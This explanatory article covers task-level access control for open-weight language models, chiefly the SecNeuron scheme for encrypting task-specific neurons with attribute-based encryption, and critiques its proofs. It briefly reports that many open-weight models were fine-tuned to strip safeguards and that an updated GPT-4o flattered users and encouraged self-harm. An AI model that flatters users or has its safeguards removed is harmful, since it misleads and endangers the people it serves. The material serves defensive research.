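# Task-Level Access Control for Open-Weight Language Models

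## What does it mean to control access to a task rather than to a whole model?

Task-level access control is a way of releasing an AI model so that each of its abilities works only for parties who meet a stated condition. Researchers have proposed it mainly for large language models, which pick up many abilities while learning to predict text. The idea comes from computer security, where administrators have long controlled who may read or change each file. Task-level control protects skills, such as writing software or answering medical questions, inside a model that other people run on their own computers.

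A hospital might want help with diagnosis but keep its patient records on its own machines, so it downloads a model instead of sending the records to an outside service. It doesn't need the model to write software, and its security staff would rather not have that ability on the network, where an intruder could use it to produce malicious code. A software firm wants the code generation but shouldn't be diagnosing anyone. Both download the same file and get everything in it. *SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses the hospital example to motivate a scheme for encrypting parts of a model. One rule it gives for the diagnosis function is (Institution = Hospital) AND (Licence = True).

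The same downloaded weights can perform different tasks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model scores 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software projects, and 57.6% on HealthBench, a test built from health conversations.

Publishing separate medical and coding models would not limit each recipient to one task, because specialising a model improves the chosen skill without removing the rest. Wang and colleagues checked two specialised models, CodeLlama (trained further on code) and DistilGPT2 (a compressed model, for stories), and found that neither had lost much on other tasks. The developer would also need a version for every capability profile, meaning the set of capabilities switched on for one recipient. Five tasks, each on or off, give 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles. The model of 6.7 billion parameters that Wang and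 colleagues encrypted takes up 6.4 GB, so the developer would have to store and serve about 205 GB for 32 versions, and a hospital whose permissions changed would have to download a different one.

### What a deployer can do with the weights

Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model uses to turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a model "open-weight" if its weights are publicly available, and notes that nobody can recall them after release. The developer trains and releases the model, the deployer (the hospital, for example) runs a copy on machines it controls, and users send requests to that copy without holding the weights.

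Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the loss of control with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served from its own computers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that it can neither revoke access nor add safeguards after release. This loss of control matters more as open-weight models improve, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced ones trail the best proprietary models by only several months.

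The usual safeguards depend on the deployer's cooperation. The deployer can delete a system prompt, the instructions that the software places ahead of the user's text, and can decline to run an input or output filter, a separate program that inspects requests or answers. In refusal training, the developer adjusts the weights themselves until the model refuses certain requests, but whoever holds the weights can adjust them again. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned (trained a little further) specifically to disable safeguards. They hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make the work onerous.

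Second, even permanent refusals would suit only requests that the developer wants to block for everybody. Writing a sorting routine is harmless, and the software firm is paying for that function. Only the hospital is barred from using it. Wang and colleagues therefore widen the meaning of abuse from harmful output to any use of a function that the deployer has no permission for. Training a separate set of refusals for each customer would cost the developer too much. Licence terms and gated downloads let the developer choose who receives the file, but everyone who receives it gets all of its functions.

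### Subjects, objects, actions and policies

Computer security has standard terms for such problems. In *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) call the party making a request the subject and the thing being protected the object. An operation, or action, is what the subject wants to do to the object, such as read, edit or execute it. A policy is the rule that determines whether the subject may do so. For example, a nurse (the subject) might ask to view (the action) a folder of heart patients' records on an office server (the object).

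Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out several of these principles in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The best known is least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The hospital's download violates this principle because the hospital needs one skill and receives all of them. Saltzer and Schroeder also call for complete mediation, which checks every access to every object, and fail-safe defaults, which deny access unless a rule permits it. An ordinary open-weight release has at most one check, at download. Refusal training also reverses the fail-safe default, since the model answers everything except what the developer thought to exclude.

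In this vocabulary, a task can be the action, so that "use for diagnosis" and "use for coding" are different things to do with one object, the model. Alternatively, the object can be the particular parameters that a task depends on. Checking an action requires someone between the subject and the object, and the developer has nobody in that position on the hospital's own machines. But the developer can lock some of the parameters before releasing them. Wang and colleagues do this with attribute-based encryption, in which only a key issued for matching attributes can decrypt the data.

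### Why roles multiply where attributes do not

Most organisations control access by role. In role-based access control (RBAC), an administrator attaches permissions to roles such as Manager or Analyst, then assigns people to those roles. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) can grant permissions without requiring roles. Hu and colleagues define it as granting or denying a subject's request to perform an operation on an object according to the attributes of the subject and object, environment conditions such as time or location, and policies written in terms of those attributes and conditions. A role can be one of the attributes, so RBAC is in some ways a special case of ABAC.

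Suppose a developer distinguishes four institution types (hospital, software firm, school, bank), three licence states (valid, expired, none) and five tasks. Defining a separate role for each combination, such as "hospital, valid licence, diagnosis", takes 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 roles. With attributes, the developer tracks 4 + 3 = 7 values and writes five policies, one for each task. The table extends this example with three regions, and then with a yes-or-no attribute for whether staff have completed a training course.

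| What the developer distinguishes | Roles | Attribute values | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 institution types, 3 licence states, 5 tasks | 60 | 7 | 5 |
| The same, with 3 regions | 180 | 10 | 5 |
| The same, with 3 regions and staff training | 360 | 12 | 5 |

Letting one role cover a whole list of tasks cuts the first row to 12 roles, but the total still multiplies with every new attribute. Security specialists call this growth role explosion. Defining separate "hospital" and "licensed" roles would not solve the problem, because the permissions of a subject's roles add up. A deployer with both roles would get whatever either one allows, and no permission could require both.

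This advantage has limits. *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) points out that n yes-or-no attributes have 2ⁿ combinations under either approach, and that ABAC may need up to 2ⁿ rules in the worst case. ABAC needs fewer rules when a policy ignores most of the combinations, as "hospital AND licensed" does. The paper also warns that ABAC permissions are hard to review, because finding out what a given party may do can mean running through a large set of rules in the right order. It proposes combining roles and attribute rules. With ten attributes, four stable and six changeable, an organisation could define at most 16 roles on the stable ones and 64 rules on the rest, instead of 1,024 roles or 1,024 rules.

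For an open-weight model, the stronger argument for attribute-based access control (ABAC) is probably that a policy can cover parties its author has never heard of. The developer does not know which hospitals will download the model next year, but a rule about licensed hospitals will still apply to them, provided that someone trustworthy vouches for their licences.

### A task, a capability and a refusal

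Controlling access at the task level means granting permission for each task separately. Wang and colleagues define tasks by datasets: the code task is a collection of public source code, the story task a set of short children's stories, and the health task a set of biomedical questions and answers. This makes a task measurable, though its name may not accurately describe its data. Their "Math" task, for example, uses a physics dataset. They also advise against defining tasks too narrowly, and would treat Python and Java programming as one task.

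A capability is what the model can do on a task, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder, in older security writing, use the word for an unforgeable ticket that proves a right of access. A refusal is a kind of output, so a model that answers "I can't help with code" may still be as good at code as before. One can test this by giving it half a program and measuring how well it predicts the next line. If the skill is intact, an adversarial prompt may still elicit it. Wang and colleagues therefore target the capability, since a model that cannot predict code has no coding skill for such a prompt to elicit.

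### Two formal aims

Wang and colleagues define success as a pair of inequalities, in which M is the original model, M′ is the version that a particular deployer can use, and P(t, M) is the performance of M on task t.

For every permitted task t: P(t, M) − P(t, M′) < γ(t)

For every barred task t: P(t, M′) < δ(t)

The tolerance γ is a small number that limits how far performance may drop on permitted tasks, and δ is the highest performance allowed on barred tasks. The developer sets both for each task, perhaps with a lower δ for health than for stories. Performance is the share of tokens (words or fragments of words) in a test text that the model predicts correctly.

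OPT-6.7B, one of the models tested, originally predicted 47.21% of tokens correctly on the health task and 71.71% on code. With a tolerance of two percentage points and a ceiling of 25%, the hospital's version would have to stay above 45.21% on health and fall below 25% on code. Meeting both requirements with the same weights is difficult, though either is trivial alone, since leaving the model untouched meets the first and erasing it meets the second.

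The ceiling is the harder of the two to set. It can't reasonably be zero, because any model that can process text in general will guess some tokens correctly. In one example, Wang and colleagues accept a code accuracy above 35% because the model no longer produced meaningful code. A ceiling therefore needs checking against the model's output, and a figure that disables one skill may leave another partly usable. The inequalities also cover only the model as the deployer first receives it, not its performance after the deployer fine-tunes it.

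A third aim of the scheme is to stop a deployer from extracting the training data behind a barred task, such as personal details the model may have memorised from a collection of emails.

### Who restricts whom

Proposals for task-level control address two situations. In one, a developer limits which tasks a deployer who holds the weights can use the model for. Wang and colleagues treat the deployer as an adversary that has permission for some tasks or none, and they assume it can inspect every parameter it receives. The hospital and the software firm are in this position, and so is a business customer that has paid for one function of a larger model.

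In the other case, a deployer restricts users who only send requests. The hospital might want to give the diagnostic function to its physicians but not to its billing office. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *No More, No Less*. They observe that deployed models almost never follow least privilege, since a single access point serves every user with the same weights. They propose setting how much of the model's internal computation each request can reach, and restoring the full model afterwards.

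Filters and system prompts work better when a deployer restricts its users, because the users cannot switch them off. Rauba and colleagues still find them unsatisfying because the relevant computation remains in the weights, and some prompt, or enough repeated attempts, may trigger it. However, the deployer chooses the setting for their own control, so it restricts a user such as the billing office but not the hospital that deploys the model. When a method is said to "restrict" a capability, readers should check whom it restricts, since a user can only try new wording while a deployer can modify the model.

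### Neurons and feed-forward layers

Several of the methods work by disabling pieces of the model called neurons. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main parts each. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. The feed-forward part, also known as the MLP, then processes each position separately. In the simple form that Wang and colleagues use, it takes in a list of numbers x and computes

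output = W_out · σ(W_in · x + b)

where W_in and W_out are tables of weights, b is a list of offsets, and σ is a simple function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one row of W_in with its offset in b and the matching column of W_out. The row measures how far x fits some pattern, and the column adds a corresponding amount to the output.

The output is therefore a sum with one term for each neuron, and deleting a neuron removes its term while the rest of the calculation goes on as before. This makes neurons convenient to lock. A model with 6.7 billion parameters has about half a million neurons. Feed-forward parts also hold a large share of a model's weights. In gpt-oss-120b, they hold 114.71 billion of the 116.83 billion parameters, by OpenAI's figures. That is an extreme case, because each layer contains 128 alternative feed-forward blocks, of which only four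 run for any given token.

A neuron is easy to remove, but it may serve more than one task. Training adjusts all the weights together, so the same neuron may help the model both write code and answer questions about drug doses. Locking that neuron to stop a hospital from using the model to code could then make the model's diagnoses worse, a side effect known as collateral loss.

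## How does a rule such as "licensed hospital" become a decryption key?

Attribute-based encryption is a form of public-key encryption in which the sender locks a message so that anyone who fits a description can open it. In ordinary public-key encryption, each recipient has a public key that anybody can use to lock a message and a private key that opens it, so the sender has to know who the recipient is. Attribute-based encryption suits developers of open-weight models, who can describe their future deployers but can't list them.

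SecNeuron, which Wang and colleagues proposed in June 2025, uses ciphertext-policy attribute-based encryption (CP-ABE). In this version of attribute-based encryption, the encrypted file contains the policy and each reader's private key contains that reader's attributes. *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption* (Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters, 2007) presents the method as a way to protect data on servers that nobody fully trusts. In the paper's example, the head agent in an FBI bribery case wants anti-corruption staff in two cities, very senior managers and one named consultant to be able to read a memo, wherever copies of it end up.

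A year earlier, Goyal, Pandey and colleagues (2006) had described the reverse arrangement in *Attribute-based encryption for fine-grained access control of encrypted data*, with attributes labelling the file and a policy inside each key. Whoever issues the keys then decides who can read what, and the sender controls only the labels. A developer that wants to write the rule for its own health function therefore needs the policy attached to the ciphertext.

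### The four steps of CP-ABE

Bethencourt and colleagues define four algorithms.

1. Setup produces a public key, which anyone may have, and a master key, which the party in charge of issuing keys (the authority) keeps secret.
2. Encryption takes the public key, a message and a policy, and returns a ciphertext with the policy attached. The sender needs no secret for this.
3. Key generation takes the master key and a list of attributes, such as "Institution = Hospital" and "Licence = True", and returns a private key for that list.
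4. Decryption takes the ciphertext and a private key, and returns the message if the attributes in the key satisfy the policy.

The message can be decrypted only if the attributes in the deployer's key satisfy the rule. This follows from the mathematics, not from a program that looks up permissions, so the deployer gains nothing by altering the decryption software. The weak point is the master key, because its holder can make a key for any attributes. In SecNeuron, the developer runs the setup, and the deployer then requests a key that matches its attributes. The encryption guarantees only that the key matches the listed attributes, so somebody still has to verify that a deployer listed as a licensed hospital is one.

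The holder of a private key can also use it to make a key that covers only some of its attributes, without asking the authority. A hospital group might do this to give its clinics their own keys. It could also make a key for an outsider, which would work as well as one from the authority.

The policy is a tree with attributes as its leaves and a gate at each branching point. An AND gate opens when all the branches below it are satisfied, an OR gate opens when at least one is, and other gates can require a number in between, such as two out of three. The tree can also compare numbers once the authority has broken them into binary digits. A deployer with the four-bit value 9 (1001 in binary) gets four attributes, one for each digit, and the policy "less than 11" becomes a small tree of AND and OR gates over those digits.

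The tree cannot directly express NOT. Extra attributes can only widen a deployer's access, so a rule such as "any institution except an arms manufacturer" would need a separate attribute, "not an arms manufacturer", which the authority gives to every other institution. Bethencourt and colleagues acknowledge that this workaround is inefficient because it doubles the number of attributes. Positive conditions also have a practical advantage, because an applicant can leave an unwelcome fact out of its application.

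### Splitting a secret along the policy tree

CP-ABE enforces an AND gate through secret sharing. To encrypt a message under (Institution = Hospital) AND (Licence = True), the sender picks a random secret number s and a random straight line whose height at 0 is s. The hospital leaf gets the line's height at 1, and the licence leaf gets its height at 2.

Suppose s is 7 and the line is q(x) = 7 + 5x. The two shares are 12 and 17. Anyone who can use both recovers the secret, because 2 × 12 − 17 = 7. Someone with only the 12 learns nothing about s, because every possible value of s fits some line through that share. For an OR gate, the sender gives each branch the whole secret. For a gate that needs k branches, the sender uses a curve that k points determine. In a larger tree, the sender repeats the procedure at each gate, starting from the top.

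Real values of s are enormous, and neither s nor its shares appear openly in the ciphertext. They appear as exponents of a fixed element g in a mathematical group where computing gˢ is easy and working back to s is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible. CP-ABE also needs a pairing, a function e that multiplies hidden exponents:

e(gᵃ, gᵇ) = e(g, g)ᵃᵇ

The sender hides the message M by multiplying it by e(g, g)^(αs), where α is a secret number fixed at setup. To recover M, the deployer must compute that factor. The authority builds each private key around a fresh random number r, so r appears in everything the key can compute. Decryption then works as follows.

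- For each attribute that the deployer holds, pairing the key with the ciphertext gives e(g, g)^(r × share).
- Combining these values up the tree, by the same rule as 2 × 12 − 17, gives e(g, g)^(rs).
- Pairing another part of the key with another part of the ciphertext gives e(g, g)^(αs + rs).
- Dividing this by e(g, g)^(rs) leaves e(g, g)^(αs), and dividing the hidden message by that leaves M.

The random r prevents collusion. An unlicensed hospital and a licensed software firm might pool their private keys, hoping to combine the hospital's "Hospital" attribute with the firm's "Licence" attribute. If the hospital's r is 3 and the firm's is 4, their combined exponent is 2 × (3 × 12) − (4 × 17) = 4. To cancel the blinding, they would need 3 × 7 = 21 with the hospital's key or 4 × 7 = 28 with the firm's. A licensed hospital whose own r is 3 gets 2 × (3 × 12) − (3 × 17) = 21, as required. Bethencourt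 and colleagues treat collusion resistance as the defining property of attribute-based encryption and exclude an earlier scheme from the category because it lacked this property.

### AES for the weights, CP-ABE for the keys

CP-ABE is too slow to encrypt a whole model by itself. Encryption takes two exponentiations (computations of the form gˢ) for every leaf in the policy, and each took about 6.4 milliseconds on the workstation that Bethencourt and colleagues used. Encrypting half a million neurons separately under a two-attribute policy would take 500,000 × 4 × 6.4 ms, or over three and a half hours. Each encryption would also protect only one group element, which holds far less data than a neuron. Hardware has improved since 2007, but the usual remedy is to encrypt most of the data with a faster cipher.

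SecNeuron uses AES, a symmetric cipher, so the same key encrypts and decrypts. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) defines the cipher as operating on 128-bit blocks. For each group of neurons, SecNeuron picks a random group element, derives an AES key from it and encrypts the neurons with that key. It then encrypts the element with CP-ABE under the group's policy. A deployer whose attributes satisfy the policy can recover the element, derive the same AES key and decrypt the neurons. CP-ABE, which is slow, therefore runs only once per group, however many neurons the group contains.

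### Sorting neurons into groups

Before encrypting anything, the developer needs a list of the neurons that matter to each task. Wang and colleagues make these lists by measuring how strongly each neuron responds to sample texts. Some neurons appear on more than one list, but each neuron gets only one AES key, so the developer has to turn the lists into groups that don't overlap.

In an example model with ten neurons, the Health task depends on neurons 1 to 4 and the Code task on neurons 4 to 7. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 form the Health-only group, and 5, 6 and 7 the Code-only group. Neuron 4 has its own group because both tasks depend on it. Neither task depends on neurons 8, 9 and 10, which form a common group.

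A neuron is either on or off each task's list, so n tasks give up to 2ⁿ groups, including the common one. Five tasks give up to 32 groups, and twenty give up to 1,048,576. The latter is about twice the number of neurons in OPT-6.7B, so at least half of those groups would be empty. The developer can drop the empty groups, although the formula that Wang and colleagues print includes every combination. Even then, in the worst case, each remaining group contains a single neuron, and CP-ABE takes as much computation as locking each neuron separately. Wang and colleagues tested at most five tasks on one language model, where the CP-ABE encryption took 0.12 seconds.

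### The hospital's rule, group by group

Each group's policy has two layers. The lower layer, which Wang and colleagues call the user-level policy, holds the developer's rule for each task, such as (Institution = Hospital) AND (Licence = True) for Health. The upper layer, or neuron-level policy, uses an OR gate to join the rules of all the tasks that use the group. Developers can edit the task rules but not the OR gates, which are a fixed part of the scheme.

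Suppose the rule for Code is (Institution = Software firm). The ten-neuron model then has four AES keys. The table shows which keys each of three deployers could open.

| Neurons | Policy on the AES key | Licensed hospital | Unlicensed hospital | Software firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 (Health only) | Hospital AND Licence | Opens | Locked | Locked |
| 5–7 (Code only) | Software firm | Locked | Locked | Opens |
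| 4 (both) | (Hospital AND Licence) OR Software firm | Opens | Locked | Opens |
| 8–10 (common) | (Hospital AND Licence) OR Software firm | Opens | Locked | Opens |

For neuron 4, the sender picks a new secret, say 9. The OR gate passes 9 unchanged to both branches, so the software firm gets it from its single attribute. On the hospital's branch, the AND gate splits it again, perhaps along the line 9 + 2x, into shares of 11 and 13. The licensed hospital combines them as 2 × 11 − 13 = 9. The unlicensed hospital can use the 11 but not the 13, so it can't recover the secret.

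The OR gate in the upper layer lets the hospital decrypt every neuron that Health uses, including some that Code also uses. An AND gate would have withheld neuron 4, which the hospital needs for diagnosis. The scheme therefore works only if the model can't write software without the Code-only neurons, which has to be tested by experiment.

The common neurons are not specific to any task, but they also have an access policy, which any permission satisfies. Without it, someone with no permissions could download the file and use whatever abilities the common neurons provide. When Wang and colleagues gave the models no keys, accuracy fell to 0% on every task.

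It's fair to ask what CP-ABE adds here, since the deployer has to request a key either way. A developer could check the hospital's licence itself and send the permitted AES keys directly. With five tasks, a hospital with permission only for Health needs at most 17 keys, one for each of the 16 groups that involve Health and one for the common group. At 128 bits each, they would total 272 bytes, less than the 694 bytes of the CP-ABE key that Wang and colleagues measured.

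The advantage of CP-ABE should appear when there are several models or developers. Anyone can encrypt a model with the same public key, and one private key opens every model whose policy its attributes satisfy, including models that don't exist yet. A medical regulator could hold the master key and certify hospitals without knowing which models they use. Wang and colleagues encrypt one model at a time and have the developer run the setup, so their experiments don't test this advantage.

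### Decrypting on the deployer's machine

The deployer downloads the whole encrypted model, including the parts it will never decrypt, together with 8.9 KB of CP-ABE ciphertexts that contain the group elements. It uses its private key to recover the AES keys it is entitled to, then has to work out which key belongs to which neuron. Wang and colleagues offer two ways to do this.

In the computation-efficient mode, the deployer also downloads a map that shows which key each neuron needs, and decrypts only the neurons for which it has the key. The map for OPT-6.7B is 513 KB, or about one byte per neuron. One byte can distinguish 256 groups, which is enough for eight tasks, but a model with more tasks might need a larger map.

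The transmission-efficient mode has no map, so the deployer tries every AES key it has on each neuron until one works. It can recognize the right key because trained weights don't look like random bytes. If the model stores its weights as floating-point numbers, a wrong key scrambles the part of each number that sets its size and produces extremely large values. In OPT, the largest incoming weight of each correctly decrypted neuron was between 0.01 and 0.17, while the values in locked neurons went to infinity.

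Weights stored as 8-bit integers need a different test because no byte can be out of range, so the software counts how often each value occurs. Encrypted data contains all 256 values about equally often, whereas some values are more common than others in trained weights. The statistic that measures this unevenness was at least thirty times larger for OPT's decrypted neurons than for its locked ones. Wang and colleagues report that their tests identified every locked neuron in all the models they tried.

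In either mode, the deployer's software then prunes (deletes) the neurons it couldn't decrypt, because they would add random numbers, some of them huge, to each layer's output. Pruning also makes the model smaller. With one task disabled, it removed about 12% of the feed-forward neurons.

### What a change of permissions costs

The main practical advantage claimed for SecNeuron is that the developer encrypts a model once and then sends only keys. Wang and colleagues measured the overhead for OPT-6.7B with five tasks.

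| Step | Who does it | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the model, once | Developer | 136.65 s | 6.4 GB + 8.9 KB |
| Issue a key for new permissions | Developer | 0.006 s | 694 bytes |
| Decrypt with the map | Deployer | 44.87 s | 513 KB more, once |
| Decrypt by trying keys | Deployer | 167.48 s | Nothing more |
| Encrypt and resend the model instead | Developer | 136.41 s | 6.4 GB |

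Each new key the developer issues is about nine million times smaller than the model. Its size and the time needed to make it don't depend on the model's size, but the key grows by two group elements for each attribute.

The deployer doesn't have to download the model again but does have to decrypt it again, which takes about 45 seconds with the map and nearly three minutes without it. Wang and colleagues write that the map limits the work to neurons whose permissions have changed, yet they report the same 44.87 seconds for an update as for the first decryption. Decryption time rises in proportion to model size, so at the same speed a model ten times larger would take about seven and a half minutes with the map and 28 minutes without it.

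The mode without the map is hard to justify on these figures. It avoids a single 513 KB download, less than 0.01% of the model's size, but adds two minutes to every decryption. It also gets slower as the number of groups grows, because in the worst case the deployer tries every key it has on every neuron.

If the developer changes a rule rather than a deployer's attributes, for instance by requiring hospitals to be accredited as well as licensed, it could leave the encrypted weights alone and lock the same group elements under the new policy. It would then only need to send out new CP-ABE ciphertexts of a few kilobytes. Adding a task is more work, because the groups of neurons change and the neurons in them need new AES keys. A deployer that has kept its old key and ciphertexts doesn't lose access when the developer issues a new key or policy.

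### What the security proof assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that SecNeuron is secure against chosen-plaintext attack (IND-CPA), a standard criterion in cryptography. The criterion is defined as a game. An attacker picks two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one of them, chosen by coin toss, and guesses which it was. The encryption is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess correctly noticeably more than 50% of the time. In the CP-ABE version, the attacker may also collect any number of private keys, as long as none of them satisfies the policy by itself, so the game covers deployers who pool their keys.

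The proof shows that anyone who could tell two SecNeuron ciphertexts apart would have to break either the CP-ABE part or the AES part, so SecNeuron is secure if both parts are. This reasoning is sound for a combination of two ciphers, but the conclusion depends on whether each part meets its own conditions. The proof covers only the bytes that a deployer can't decrypt, so it doesn't address how much a model can do with the neurons that the deployer has decrypted, or what happens if two deployers with different permissions pool theirs.

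Bethencourt and colleagues proved the CP-ABE scheme secure in the generic group model, an idealised setting in which an attacker can only perform the group's basic operations and can't exploit how a particular group represents its elements. They describe this as a limitation and suggest looking for a proof from more standard assumptions. Security in practice also depends on the size of the group. Their implementation used a 160-bit group, for which the best general attacks need roughly 2⁸⁰ steps. Wang and colleagues report using the Charm software library for CP-ABE but don't name the group.

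SecNeuron runs AES in counter mode, one of the five modes of operation in NIST's *Special Publication 800-38A* (2001). Counter mode encrypts a series of counter values rather than the data itself. It then combines the resulting stream of random-looking bits with the data by XOR, which flips a bit of the data wherever the stream has a 1. Applying the same stream again restores the data. This suits SecNeuron because a deployer can decrypt any neuron without decrypting the others.

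Counter mode is secure only if no counter value is used twice under the same key. If two pieces of data are encrypted with the same stretch of the stream, XORing their ciphertexts cancels it. An observer then learns the XOR of the two original messages, as Trail of Bits' *Friends don’t let friends reuse IVs* (2024) explains. For a model, that would reveal which bits differ between the weights of two locked neurons. Someone who already knew one neuron's weights, perhaps from an earlier unencrypted release, could work out the other's.

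Wang and colleagues' published algorithm sets the counter to the neuron's index n, then encrypts the neuron's incoming weights, outgoing weights and offset with the group's AES key. It doesn't show how the counter values stay distinct after that. The counter normally goes up by one for every 128-bit block, as Texas Instruments describes in the documentation for its encryption hardware, so a row of 4,096 one-byte weights uses 256 counter values. If neuron 100 uses values 100 to 355 for its incoming weights, and neuron 101 in the same group uses 101 to 356, the two share 255 values.

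The algorithm also does not specify whether the count continues from the incoming to the outgoing weights or restarts. It is unclear whether n numbers the neurons across the whole model or restarts in each layer. If it restarts, neurons in different layers could begin from the same value.

The software itself may still be secure. The usual solution is to divide the 128-bit counter into a part that identifies the message and a part that counts blocks. If n fills only the identifying part, neurons with different indices can't collide. OPC Foundation's *AES-CTR*, part of a specification for industrial communication, gives such a layout, with four bytes that come with the key, eight for the message and four for counting blocks. An equivalent line in SecNeuron's algorithm would remove most of the doubt. Without it, readers can't tell from the algorithm whether SecNeuron implements counter mode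 correctly, as the proof requires.

The stated length of the AES key is also inconsistent. The encryption and decryption algorithms both derive a "64-bit AES key" from the group element, but when discussing their results, Wang and colleagues say an attacker would have to search 2¹²⁸ possibilities, which implies a 128-bit key. The NIST standard for AES allows only keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. The 64 may be a misprint, or the software may derive 64 random bits and stretch them to the required length, which would make the encryption much weaker. An attacker testing a trillion keys a second would get through 2⁶⁴ of them in about seven months, but would need some 10¹⁹ years for 2¹²⁸. The attacker could easily check each guess with the same test that recognises a correctly decrypted neuron.

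A revised paper could clear up both points, but none seems to have appeared by spring 2026. The dblp page *Haohua Du*, which lists one co-author's publications and was last updated on 4 April 2026, includes SecNeuron only as the 2025 preprint. Anyone who builds on the scheme should therefore fix the counter layout and use a full 128-bit key. Neither change would add noticeably to the overhead that Wang and colleagues measured.

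## How is a task matched to particular neurons, and does locking them work?

SecNeuron encrypts the neurons the developer chooses to lock, so how well it restricts a task depends on how well the developer has identified that task's neurons. To identify them, Wang and colleagues run sample texts from each task through the model and record every neuron's activation, the number that its outgoing weights multiply. They use the average absolute value of a neuron's activation as its importance to the task. The measure comes from Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, who used it to delete abilities from models permanently. They reasoned that most neurons' activations stay close to zero most of the time, so a neuron that becomes active on computer code probably helps the model handle code.

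### Scoring neurons

A neuron that responds strongly to code may respond just as strongly to everything else. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, based on whichever other task activates the neuron most:

score(t, n) = I(t, n) − λ × max I(t′, n)

I(t, n) is the importance of neuron n to task t, the maximum runs over all other tasks t′, and λ is a number the developer chooses. The table applies the rule to three invented neurons and two tasks, with λ = 0.5.

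| Neuron | Importance to Health | Importance to Code | Health score | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 | 7 − 0.5 × 4 = 5 | 4 − 0.5 × 7 = 0.5 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 − 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 8 − 0.5 × 8 = 4 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 4 − 0.5 × 7 = 0.5 | 7 − 0.5 × 4 = 5 |

B would rank first for both tasks if importance were the only criterion, so a developer who deleted it to prevent coding would also damage the model's diagnoses. With the penalty, C ranks first for Code and A ranks first for Health. Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings and found that using the penalty did more harm to barred tasks for the same harm to permitted ones.

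The developer then chooses a fraction τ, which determines how far down each ranking to go. Starting from the top, the algorithm adds neurons to a task's list as long as their combined score stays below τ times the total. In the example, each task's scores add up to 9.5. With τ = 0.6, the limit is 5.7, so the algorithm adds C, which scores 5, to the Code list and stops before B, which would bring the sum to 9. With τ = 0.96, the limit is 9.12, so it adds B to both lists.

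The hospital can decrypt B at either threshold, because B is a common neuron at the lower one and is shared by Health and Code at the higher one. But a deployer with permission only for a third task, such as Story, would lose B at the higher threshold unless B is also on the Story list. Raising τ generally locks more neurons, which weakens barred tasks further and increases the collateral loss. Wang and colleagues choose τ by experiment and use the same value for every task, but they suggest a higher value for sensitive tasks such as Health.

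### How many tasks fit in one model

Since the hospital keeps the neurons that Health and Code share, locking the remaining Code neurons has to be enough to prevent coding. Wang and colleagues express this requirement as the Task Controllability Principle. The principle holds if the developer can pick a set of neurons from each task's list, here called its reserved set, so that:

- no two tasks' reserved sets have a neuron in common, and
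- removing a task's reserved set brings performance on that task below its ceiling, δ.

They report that about 15% of the neurons are enough for each task. Since the reserved sets can't overlap, the model has room for only so many. Let C(t) be the minimal critical set for task t, meaning the smallest set of neurons whose removal brings t below its ceiling, regardless of other tasks. A task's reserved set can't be smaller than its minimal critical set. If the reserved sets all fit into the model side by side, the sizes of the minimal critical sets can't add up to more than the number of neurons in the model:

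|C(1)| + |C(2)| + … + |C(k)| ≤ |M|

Here k is the number of tasks and |M| is the number of neurons. If every task needed at least 15% of the neurons, six tasks would take up at least 90% and a seventh would exceed the limit.

Meeting this capacity bound is necessary but not sufficient, because the bound depends only on the number of neurons, not on which ones they are. Suppose that in a ten-neuron model, the only way to disable Health is to remove neurons 1, 2 and 3, and the only way to disable Code is to remove 3, 4 and 5. The two sets contain six neurons in total, which is within the bound, but both tasks need neuron 3 in their reserved set, so the developer can't satisfy the principle for both.

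Nobody can search every combination of half a million neurons for the smallest critical set, so Wang and colleagues suggest removing neurons in order of importance until performance falls below the ceiling. This may remove more neurons than necessary, so totals that exceed the size of the model are a warning that the tasks may not fit, but don't prove it.

### What deployers gain by pooling their keys

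Suppose one deployer has permission for Health, another has permission for Story, and together they want to write code. Wang and colleagues prove a collusion theorem that covers three things the deployers might try. The deployers can't work out the AES key for the Code-only neurons from the keys they have, because the developer chose each key at random. CP-ABE prevents them from merging their attributes to satisfy the policy for Code. They can combine the neurons that Code shares with Health and with Story, but the theorem relies on the Task Controllability Principle to ensure that these neurons are not enough to write code.

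The principle as printed is too weak for that last step. It keeps the reserved sets apart from each other, but not from the rest of the other tasks' lists. For example, neurons 1 to 4 might be on the Health list and 4 to 7 on the Code list, with 1 and 2 reserved for Health and 4 and 5 for Code. The reserved sets don't overlap, so the principle holds. But the hospital can decrypt neuron 4 because it is on the Health list, and if the model loses its coding skill only when 4 and 5 are both missing, the hospital can use it to code without colluding with anyone. Requiring each task's reserved set to avoid the other tasks' whole lists would fix this, and seems to be what Wang and colleagues intend.

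The theorem also doesn't cover deployers who combine their permissions. If a hospital with permission for diagnosis and a software firm with permission for coding share what they have decrypted, both can do both tasks. A group with permission for every task can rebuild the original model. Wang and colleagues say this should be handled by the access policy or by a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that keeps data hidden from the machine's owner.

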